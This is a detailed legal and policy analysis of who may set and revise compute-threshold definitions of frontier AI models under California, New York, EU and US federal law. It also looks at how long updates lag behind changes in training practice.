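A statute that the California Legislature passes in an ordinary session normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. SB 53 became law in late September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The Legislature could enact a recommendation from the department's first report on the same schedule a little over two years later.

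| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Department stops accepting input | 1 June 2026 |
| Department's first report is due | 1 January 2027 |
| Legislative session starts in earnest | 4 January 2027 |
| Both houses pass a bill | By about mid-September 2027 |
| Governor signs it | By about mid-October 2027 |
| New definition takes effect | 1 January 2028 |

The session's start date comes from White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The dates for passage and signature follow the Legislature's usual calendar. On this schedule, a new definition takes effect a year after the report and 19 months after the department stopped accepting input. If the bill stalls in 2027 and passes in 2028, the new definition takes effect on 1 January 2029, 31 months after input closed.

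This calendar complicates an annual review. The department's second report is due on 1 January 2028, the day a change enacted in 2027 would take effect, so the department would have to assess the new definition before any company had applied it.

The Legislature can act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law. Two-thirds of the members of each house must vote for it, or 54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The bill must also explain why immediate effect is necessary to preserve public peace, health or safety. Committees normally can't hear a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so a bill introduced on 4 January 2027 could have its first hearing in early February. With enough support it might become law in March or April, about ten months after input closed. Lawmakers would find urgency easier to justify after a serious incident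 than for a routine adjustment to a number.

### The bill that came before the report

The Legislature can change the definitions without waiting for the department, and lawmakers have already proposed changes. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from the Government Operations Agency for mandatory safety standards and oversight. The Department of Technology is part of that agency, but these recommendations were separate from the department's annual review.

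Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 on 7 December, 25 days before the department's report was due. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) says that the bill's strictest duties would apply to large frontier developers, identified by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would replace the present revenue test. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25, and that it implements the administration's November recommendations and in places goes further.

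A cut to 10^25 is hard to reconcile with the target in section 22757.14, since the largest training runs now use far more compute. The department might have struggled to recommend it, and the Attorney General could not have used the July 2025 power to bring in developers far behind the frontier. The Legislature can change the law's purpose and duties along with the number. AB 1 would bring smaller models into the law but reserve embedded evaluators, outside experts whom the state would assign to work inside companies, for the biggest spenders. An agency that could change only the threshold would have had to apply the existing duties to every developer it added.

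AB 1 would give California the same compute threshold as the EU, but the two might not count the same activities toward it. The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data. If AB 1 kept SB 53's list of activities, it would still be unclear whether California counts it too.

If AB 1 passed in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, the same date as a bill based on the department's report. The report could still affect the outcome, because lawmakers can amend AB 1 in committee during 2027. A recommendation on rollouts, synthetic data or modified models would probably have a better chance as an amendment to AB 1 than as a separate bill about how to count operations, because AB 1 already has powerful supporters. Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the Attorney General a co-sponsor.

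## Other American laws, orders and bills: who may change the definition

Congress has never enacted a compute threshold for AI models, so federal definitions have come from presidential orders and from a rule an agency proposed under one of those orders. An order can give an agency much more control over the definition than California gave its Department of Technology, but the next president can revoke the order in a day.

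### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered reports to the federal government on very capable models and large computing clusters. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to define, and "update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Until the Secretary defined them, a company had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The interim threshold for clusters was a speed of 10^20 operations per second.

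This power covered every part of the counting rule, including the choice of compute as the test. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them had a veto. The order was much vaguer about when Commerce should act and what the threshold should achieve. It set no date for the first definition, and "regular" could have meant every year or every five years. California's SB 1047 would have let its agency change less of the rule, but it would have set a yearly deadline and stated an aim.

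Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the order directed Commerce to require the reports using its authority under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial preparedness.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), kept 10^26 as the main threshold and left out the lower one for biological data. It also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Companies would have had to report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and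 Computing Clusters*, and include activities planned for the next six months.

The proposal also changed what the threshold applied to. The order's fallback covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule covered any "training run" above that figure. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and months later spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the fallback threshold. But if the two stages are separate runs, neither exceeds 10^26, and the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Commerce might have answered that the whole sequence was one process of learning. It would have needed to settle the question in a final rule, because the distinction matters more as developers move compute into later stages.

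The public had until 11 October to comment. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. A regulation would have made later updates slower than the order's wording suggests, because Commerce would normally have had to propose each new number, take comments and publish a final version.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and Commerce never issued a final rule. The fallback value was therefore the only general threshold the order had. The Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later administration could have tried to finish the rule, but Commerce no longer had an instruction to do so.

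### The 2026 order and the director of the NSA

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at cyber operations, and sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but does not need their consent.

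The designation matters less than its counterparts in other laws because participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval.

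Within that regime, the NSA director has more freedom over the definition than Commerce had under Biden's order. The director can change the benchmarks and the threshold at any time, because the order requires the agencies to "maintain" the process but prescribes no public notice, comment period or interval between reviews. A change could in principle take only days, and nobody outside the government would necessarily know about it except the companies the government chose to tell.

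The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to complete the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. A White House official told The Next Web that the framework was complete by the deadline. The administration does not plan to publish it, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) lists the thresholds and the models included among the details unknown to the public and much of the industry. The NSA may use a compute threshold internally to decide which models to test, but none is public.

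A capability test avoids the problems that changes in training methods create for counting compute. The benchmark can detect that a small distilled model is able to break into a well-defended network, even if no one knows how much compute its teacher used or how many rollouts the developer discarded. But the NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside the order.

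De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some of the testing should stay secret but argues that the trigger for review doesn't have to. The government has long published unclassified limits in its export controls, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public compute or capability screen for AI, backed by tests for dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria. A developer could then see when the screen changed, even if it couldn't see the benchmark. However, someone would have to keep the public number up to date, and Commerce never finished that job under the earlier order.

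### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, with SB 53 as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only the legislature can change a definition in a state statute, unless the statute expressly gives someone else that power.

New York has already rewritten its definition once. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The legislature's original bill required a frontier model to exceed 10^26 operations and to have cost more than $100 million in compute. Distilled models had a separate test with a lower cost threshold.

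Accounts of the law still differ on whether it keeps the $100 million cost floor. It probably does not, since the amendments brought in California's language, as Maldonado reports, and California's definition of a frontier model has no cost floor.

The cost floor would have noticeably affected who was covered. At half their peak speed, Nvidia's H100 chips need about 56 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $112 million, so a model just over the compute threshold would also have passed the cost test. At $1.50 an hour, it costs $84 million, and the same model would not have been covered. Its developer could have used almost 1.2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Cheaper chips would have raised the effective threshold without anyone amending the law, even if models had become more dangerous.

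It is less certain whether New York or Illinois also copied California's annual review. If they did, officials can recommend a new definition but cannot adopt it. New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. A general rulemaking power could let such an office clarify ambiguous wording, for example by deciding whether "reinforcement learning" includes discarded rollouts. To replace a number in the statute, the office would need an express power like the one the July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General.

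A copied definition also does not change when the original does. If California enacts AB 1 with a threshold of 10^25, New York's threshold will remain at 10^26 until its own legislature changes it. A developer with a model trained using 4 × 10^25 operations would then be covered in California but not in New York.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Of the 2026 federal bills, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed mechanism for changing a threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the version that went to committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

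The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an initial compute threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 53, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the threshold but may not lower it below 10^26 or switch to another test.

The same power covers the money thresholds that sort developers into tiers. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that every developer of a frontier model would have to produce transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The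 low revenue threshold for the "large" tier would cover some start-ups that California's revenue test misses, but not companies with no revenue.

The limits on the Under Secretary's power can conflict with the criteria for using it. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are often a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could change the law to cover them.

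The Under Secretary may be able to lower the threshold after raising it. The bill authorises an increase in the figure "specified" in the statute, which would still be 10^26 even after a regulation had raised the threshold to 10^27. If 10^27 proved too high, a new regulation setting the threshold at 3 × 10^26 would arguably remain within the power. On a stricter reading, the Under Secretary can only ever raise the current threshold. The first reading is better because the criteria require each threshold to fit the risk, and an official who could never correct a mistake would have good reason not to raise the threshold at all.

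The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. California's department reports more often and can recommend a lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act does not require a recommendation to Congress when the threshold is too high.

Any increase would go through notice and comment, and could take effect no earlier than 180 days after the final regulation is published. If the Under Secretary published a threshold of 5 × 10^26 on 1 March 2028, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations would remain covered until at least 28 August, and would have to report a serious incident that happened on 20 August. Because thresholds mostly go up, the delay would mainly keep companies under duties that the Under Secretary has already decided they don't need, whereas such delays normally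 give newly covered companies time to prepare.

The Under Secretary has much less power over the list of activities. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the list ends with any "other substantial modification", and the Under Secretary must issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. Those criteria could affect the count in marginal cases. However, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, when that change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Releasing weights takes no training compute, and generating synthetic data, which takes a great deal, is hard to describe as a change in deployment. A developer that wanted to leave synthetic data out of its total would have a better argument under this wording than under California's "other material modifications",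 and the Under Secretary could not override the statutory definition to stop it.

The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which is accurate for the count of compute. The one-way design protects smaller developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach. It also rests on the assumption that the threshold will more often be too low than too high, which is less plausible if smaller models keep becoming more capable.

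Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, which may also change the Under Secretary's powers.

### The other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as also covering workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. According to De Mooy, its compute threshold was also 10^26. The two sponsors therefore settled on the number early, and the July bill is the better guide to how they wanted to revise it.

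Two proposals from late 2026 would give the Commerce Department much more power over the models they cover. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

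A regulator can have strong powers over covered models without having the power to decide which models are covered. It might be able to halt a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, but have no authority over a more dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25. Hashim and colleagues compare the duties and enforcement powers in the bills, but not who would set or revise their coverage. Who decides coverage deserves more attention in a licensing bill than in a reporting bill, because under licensing a company whose model is covered could lose the right to release it.

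The SAFE AI Act could also introduce a compute count by another route. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input. If CAISI limited how much a company could use, it would have to decide whether rollouts, discarded samples and failed experiments counted toward the limit. A developer would have more reason to argue over those questions than under a reporting law, because each operation left out of the count would let it use one more for training. Most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

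### Fixed, recommended and agency-set definitions

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without the National Assembly. The American measures below range from a number that only a legislature can change to a classified test controlled by one official.

| Law, order or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Type of definition | Who can change it, and how | What the power reaches |
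|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Fixed, or recommended if they copied California's review | The state legislature, by statute | Everything |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Recommended | The Department of Technology advises every year; the Legislature decides | Advice on the whole definition |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Agency-set | The Government Operations Agency, by yearly regulation with a board's approval | Two compute thresholds, up or down |
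| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Pending; a revised version exists | Agency-set within limits | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Compute and money thresholds, but no lower than the statutory figures |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Agency-set, with a fallback of 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | The number, the activities, the method and the choice of test |
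| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Agency-set and classified | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The level of cyber capability; no public compute figure |

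## How far a legislature may delegate the definition

A legislature can delegate updates to a compute rule only within limits. In the EU, a treaty limits the powers that the Commission may receive. In the United States, the Constitution sets a loose limit, and the Supreme Court has become warier of agencies that claim powers Congress did not clearly grant. These limits matter little when an agency changes a number, but much more when it changes what counts as training or replaces compute with another test.

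### Article 290 and essential elements

Delegated acts rest on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which, as the think tank cep reproduces it, allows a law to empower the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law. The essential elements stay with the legislature. The law must also explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. A delegated act can therefore be invalid because it deals with an essential element, or because it exceeds the power the law defines, even on a minor point.

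The treaty does not define "essential". The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on crossing its external borders, allowed "additional measures" on surveillance under a simplified procedure. The Council used that procedure to adopt rules on what border guards could do during joint operations at sea, including stopping and searching ships and handing the people on board to a non-EU country. The Court annulled the whole decision because giving guards such powers required a political choice between conflicting interests and could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. It held that what counts as essential must be decided on objective factors that judges can review, rejecting the Council and Commission's argument that the legislature alone decides.

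That procedure predates Article 290, but *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, a commentary on the case, argues that the Court's account of essential elements still applies under the article. It also notes that the Parliament could sue even though it had failed to veto the measure. A new compute threshold could therefore be challenged in court even if the legislature did not block it during the objection period.

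A later case, on the EU's Taxonomy Regulation, is closer to compute thresholds. The regulation sets out when an investment counts as environmentally sustainable. The legislature wrote the general conditions, such as a substantial contribution to limiting climate change, and left the Commission to write detailed technical criteria. In 2022 the Commission used this power to include some gas and nuclear projects. One of its criteria for new gas plants was a limit of 270 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Austria sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025). According to the law firm Proskauer, the court held that the technical criteria were not essential elements.

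EREF (2025), a renewable energy federation, complained that the General Court's taxonomy ruling gives the Commission broad leeway on politically sensitive matters. If that is right, a fierce argument over whether to raise the 10^25 threshold would not make the number an essential element, which only the legislature may decide. But the ruling is a limited guide to the AI threshold, because the General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts and the taxonomy mainly governs what companies and investors may describe as sustainable. The systemic-risk category brings safety duties and fines, so judges might look harder at a decision to widen it.

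What the Commission may do under a delegation also depends on the verb the legislature uses. *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) lists a 2016 judgment on the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU infrastructure fund, among the cases on the difference between amending a law and supplementing it. The Court of Justice explained in that judgment that a power to amend lets the Commission change or repeal non-essential text, while a power to supplement lets it only fill in what the legislature left open, in a way that complies with the rest of the law. The fund's rules let the Commission "detail" funding priorities, which the Court treated as a power to supplement. The AI Act also uses "detail" for measurement methods in Article 53(5), but it uses "amend" for the thresholds in Article 51(3). The Commission can therefore replace a threshold, but its measurement methods have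 to fit the Act as it stands.

### Three changes to the European rule

The number 10^25 is almost certainly non-essential. The Parliament and the Council decided that the category was for the most capable models, set the duties that follow, and listed the threshold among the things the Commission may amend. An extreme change, such as lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23, would be different. The Commission's guidelines already use that figure to indicate that a model is general-purpose. The Commission would therefore presume systemic risk in nearly every general-purpose model, and the Act's two levels of duties would largely merge into one. The Court reserves political choices of that kind for the legislature.

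Counting rollouts is legally harder because a legislature must explicitly define the scope of the power it delegates, and the Act delegates thresholds and calculation methods without clearly delegating the list of activities. The question itself is not essential, since whether a discarded sample counts is about as technical as an emissions limit for a gas plant. Some redefinitions would fail on both grounds. If the Commission counted the compute a model uses to answer customers' questions, a modest model could enter the category by being popular, and the total would no longer measure what went into making the model.

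Whether the delegated power allows compute to be replaced depends on what replaces it. Adding a second presumption based on benchmark scores would leave the Act's basic test of high-impact capabilities intact, and Article 51(3) mentions benchmarks. Deleting the compute presumption would be riskier, because a power to keep thresholds in line with the state of the art seems to imply that a threshold remains. Only the legislature could adopt a test based on the provider's revenue, because it would change whom the category is meant to cover.

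A provider that persuaded a court to annul a new threshold might not get immediate relief. In the border case, the Court kept the annulled rules in effect until new ones replaced them.

### *Loper Bright* and the small electric motor

For forty years, American agencies had considerable room to interpret unclear definitions, because the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision (1984) required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, that any other reading "is not permissible", and that judges must find the best meaning for themselves.

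An agency's view can still persuade a judge. It carries more weight if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed, and if the agency has stuck to it.

Congress can also avoid the problem by expressly letting an agency define a term. *Loper Bright* cites a labour law that exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" and lets the Secretary of Labor define those words. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) mentions a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the environmental agency declares to be one. When Congress delegates this way, a court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its power and reasoned properly, but does not choose the definition itself.

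*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute about motors. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The law defined these as general-purpose motors built in certain frame sizes in accordance with a 1987 industry publication, and set no limit on their power. In 2010 the department set standards for motors between a quarter and three horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which had issued the 1987 publication, objected that nothing above one horsepower was small.

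FindLaw reproduces the appeals court's 2011 decision in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy*. The department had checked manufacturers' catalogues and found three-horsepower motors in small frames sold as general-purpose motors. The court held that the definition did not clearly exclude these motors and that the department's choice to include them was reasonable, which was enough to uphold that choice under *Chevron*.

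The energy law required standards for small electric motors but did not expressly authorise the department to define the term. According to *Legal Considerations*, a court that found no implied power to define it would now compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The department might well win anyway, because the 2011 court noted that Congress had given a horsepower range for another class of motors but not for these, which is a good argument under either approach.

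The department would lose the freedom to change its interpretation. The 2011 court deliberately left open whether "general purpose" always referred to the 1987 publication, because later editions also covered enclosed motors and the department might one day want to regulate those. A court looking for the single best meaning has less reason to leave such a question open, and once it answers, the agency cannot switch to another reasonable reading.

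### An agency that starts counting rollouts

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires reports on any model "trained using more than 10^26 operations". The law tells the Commerce Department to collect the reports but does not authorise the department to define the phrase. For two years the department's forms cover only pre-training and weight updates. In 2029 the department issues a regulation that also counts rollouts, including discarded ones.

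A developer has trained a model like the one in the earlier worked count, but with ten times the compute. The model's total is 9.6 × 10^25 under the old forms and 1.06 × 10^26 under the new regulation, so the developer sues. Before 2024, the department would probably have won easily, because "trained using" is ambiguous and counting rollouts is a reasonable reading of it. Now the court has to decide for itself what the phrase means.

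The developer would argue that only updates train the model, and that the model also generates text for customers every day. The department has the better argument, since reinforcement learning needs rollouts, while answering customers plays no part in making the model. But the department could not rely much on its expertise after two years of asking for something else. Its case would be even weaker for counting the compute used to train a separate reward model, or to produce synthetic data bought from another company.

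A more detailed statute could narrow the department's authority. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an emergency powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs, partly because the law named nine kinds of action and never mentioned tariffs or duties. If a compute law listed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but omitted synthetic data, a developer could similarly argue that the department may not count compute used for synthetic data. A catch-all phrase at the end of the list would help the department, but only for activities that resemble the ones listed.

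If the department lost, it could not count rollouts until Congress changed the law. If it won because the best reading of "trained" includes every rollout, a later administration could not exclude the discarded ones. A fixed meaning can still cover a technique invented after the law passed, but a court would decide whether it does.

The developer also has to object in time. Zodiac, a maker of swimming pool equipment, challenged another of the Energy Department's motor rules, arguing that the department had no power to make it. In *Zodiac Pool Systems LLC v. US Department of Energy* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused to consider the argument because nobody had raised it while the department was writing the rule and Zodiac had itself asked for a rule. The decision is not binding precedent, but it applies an old principle that *Loper Bright* did not change. A developer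 that thinks rollouts fall outside the law should say so in its comments on the proposed regulation.

### The nondelegation and major questions doctrines

Express authority solves the *Loper Bright* problem, but the Constitution also limits what Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its power to legislate, though it may leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This limit is weak. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

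The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is helpful to anyone drafting a compute law. Congress had told the communications regulator to subsidise an "evolving level" of telephone and internet services, and to update it as technology advanced. By six votes to three, the Court rejected the challengers' argument that this let the regulator redefine the programme as it pleased. Although the subsidised services could change, the regulator had to choose them by fixed criteria, which required them to be essential, widely used and affordable.

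Congress could define "frontier model" in the same way. It could set the aim, such as covering the models most likely to cause catastrophic harm, and let the agency change the technical test as training changes. Congress would not need to set an upper or lower limit on the number of operations. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* wanted a numerical cap on the money the regulator could raise. The Court replied that a requirement in words might restrain an agency considerably, whereas a cap of $5 trillion would have no effect.

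The Court also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter, such as the definition of "country elevators", a kind of grain store. A definition of training compute is fairly close to a narrow technical matter when it decides who files a report, but less so in a licensing law, where it decides which products a company may sell. The statute should also let the courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed it. A secret threshold like the one in Executive Order 14409 would be harder to defend in a compulsory law, since a developer could not check it against Congress's aim.

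The major questions doctrine is the greater risk. It concerns how courts read a statute, not whether the statute is valid. When an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance, courts require clear authorisation from Congress, and vague wording is not enough. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2023 to hold that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not let the government cancel $430 billion of loans.

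It is harder to judge how strong the major questions doctrine is now. Six justices agreed in *Learning Resources* that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. A majority may still accept the doctrine, because the main dissent argued for an exception to it in foreign affairs. An agency that defended an AI rule on national security grounds might benefit from such an exception, but it could not rely on one for a rule that mostly governs domestic companies.

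Counting rollouts under a reporting law is probably not a major question, because it would only make a few more companies file reports. *Legal Considerations* describes a harder case, in which Congress creates a licensing system and lets an agency define and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses only a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of model that achieves advanced capabilities with little compute. Although the statute's wording seems broad enough to allow this, a sceptical court might doubt that Congress had clearly authorised a larger licensing system based on a less objective test, especially after the agency had relied on compute alone for so long.

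### California's rule on delegation

*Loper Bright* does not bind California's courts when they interpret state law. Under the state's own nondelegation doctrine, the Legislature must make the fundamental policy decisions and give adequate direction, and an agency may then fill in the details. This test is not hard to meet. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court accepted a proposed city ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to pay in neighbouring Los Angeles, even though other governments would set the amount.

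SB 1047 and the July 2025 text of SB 53 both delegated power with a stated aim and a list of factors, the first for setting thresholds and the second for the Attorney General's power. Both delegations would probably have survived a challenge, so the Legislature's decision to keep control of SB 53's definitions was political. An express power would also have protected the agency's choices, because California courts review regulations made under delegated lawmaking power more lightly than an agency's interpretation of a statute.

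### Three ways to write the delegation

A narrow delegation gives the agency the number and nothing else, as SB 1047 did:

> The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the figure of 10^26 operations in this section, so that it covers models at the frontier of development.

A middle version adds the counting rule:

> The Secretary shall by regulation define "training compute" for this section, including which activities before a model's release count and how developers must measure or estimate their compute, and may raise or lower the figure of 10^26 operations. The regulations shall aim to cover only models at the frontier of development.

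The broad version follows Executive Order 14110 and leaves the choice of test open:

> The Secretary shall define, and update as needed, the technical conditions under which a model is a frontier model.

| Change the agency wants to make | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold to 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count discarded rollouts | Only if the statute already covers them | Yes | Yes |
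| Prescribe an assumed size for a closed model that supplied training data | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Cover a distilled model because its teacher is a frontier model | No | No | Yes, on the wording |
| Replace compute with a capability test | No | No | Yes on the wording, but open to challenge |

The narrow version is the safest in court but the most likely to become outdated. Suppose a new method produces frontier models with 10^24 operations, while dozens of developers still use 10^25 to train weaker models by older methods. No compute threshold could then cover the new models without also covering all the weaker ones, because the weaker ones used more compute.

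*Legal Considerations* recounts that American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The government had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

The broad version could handle that, but it invites the challenges described above. It states no aim, so a court would have to look for an intelligible principle elsewhere in the statute. It also doesn't mention a capability test, so an agency that adopted one would be relying on general words for its most controversial decision. Another objection is that it would be undemocratic for unelected officials to decide whom the law covers.

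More explicit wording can meet much of the legal difficulty. Congress could take the middle version and add one sentence:

> If the Secretary finds that training compute no longer identifies models at the frontier of development, the regulations may use measured capabilities in its place.

An agency that switched to a capability test would then have an express power, an aim and a condition to satisfy. A developer could still argue that the agency's finding was wrong, but would struggle to argue that Congress had not foreseen the change. If both compute and capability tests failed, however, the agency would again need a new statute.

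In the EU, the broad version would probably fail under Article 290, because "technical conditions" does not explicitly define the content and scope of the power. The middle version could satisfy the article if the legislature added a time limit. It would also settle whether the Commission can change the list of activities, which the AI Act leaves unclear. The extra sentence on capabilities would be easier to defend in the AI Act than in most laws, because high-impact capabilities are already the Act's basic test.

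## How far updates lag behind training practice

Even an agency with full power to redefine training compute needs time to do so. Update lag begins when developers change how they train models and ends when a rule that accounts for the change comes into force. In between, someone has to notice the change, draft a new rule, consult on it, adopt it and wait for it to take effect. Procedural law sets time limits for some of these stages, but not for noticing the change.

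### Noticing the change

Companies hold much of the evidence about training practice. OpenAI's base models (models after pre-training) started to improve much faster around February 2026, but outsiders could see this in detail only on 22 November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the company's measurements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the decision to publish took some thought because the figures show competitors where the company stands. A regulator that relied on the published measurements could not have started drafting an update until about nine months after the change.

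Public benchmarks are also slow to reveal a change, because analysts need enough later results to distinguish it from noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A fuller test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), appeared two years later. It compared several trend lines on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Many people had suspected the acceleration much earlier, but an agency that expects to defend its rule in court needs stronger evidence.

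The Commission could shorten this stage by requiring, under Article 53(6), separate compute figures for pre-training, rollouts and synthetic data.

### American rulemaking, step by step

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final version. It must then wait at least 30 days before the rule applies, or 60 if the rule has large economic effects. According to *Legal Considerations*, it takes several months to several years to get from the start of this process to the final rule.

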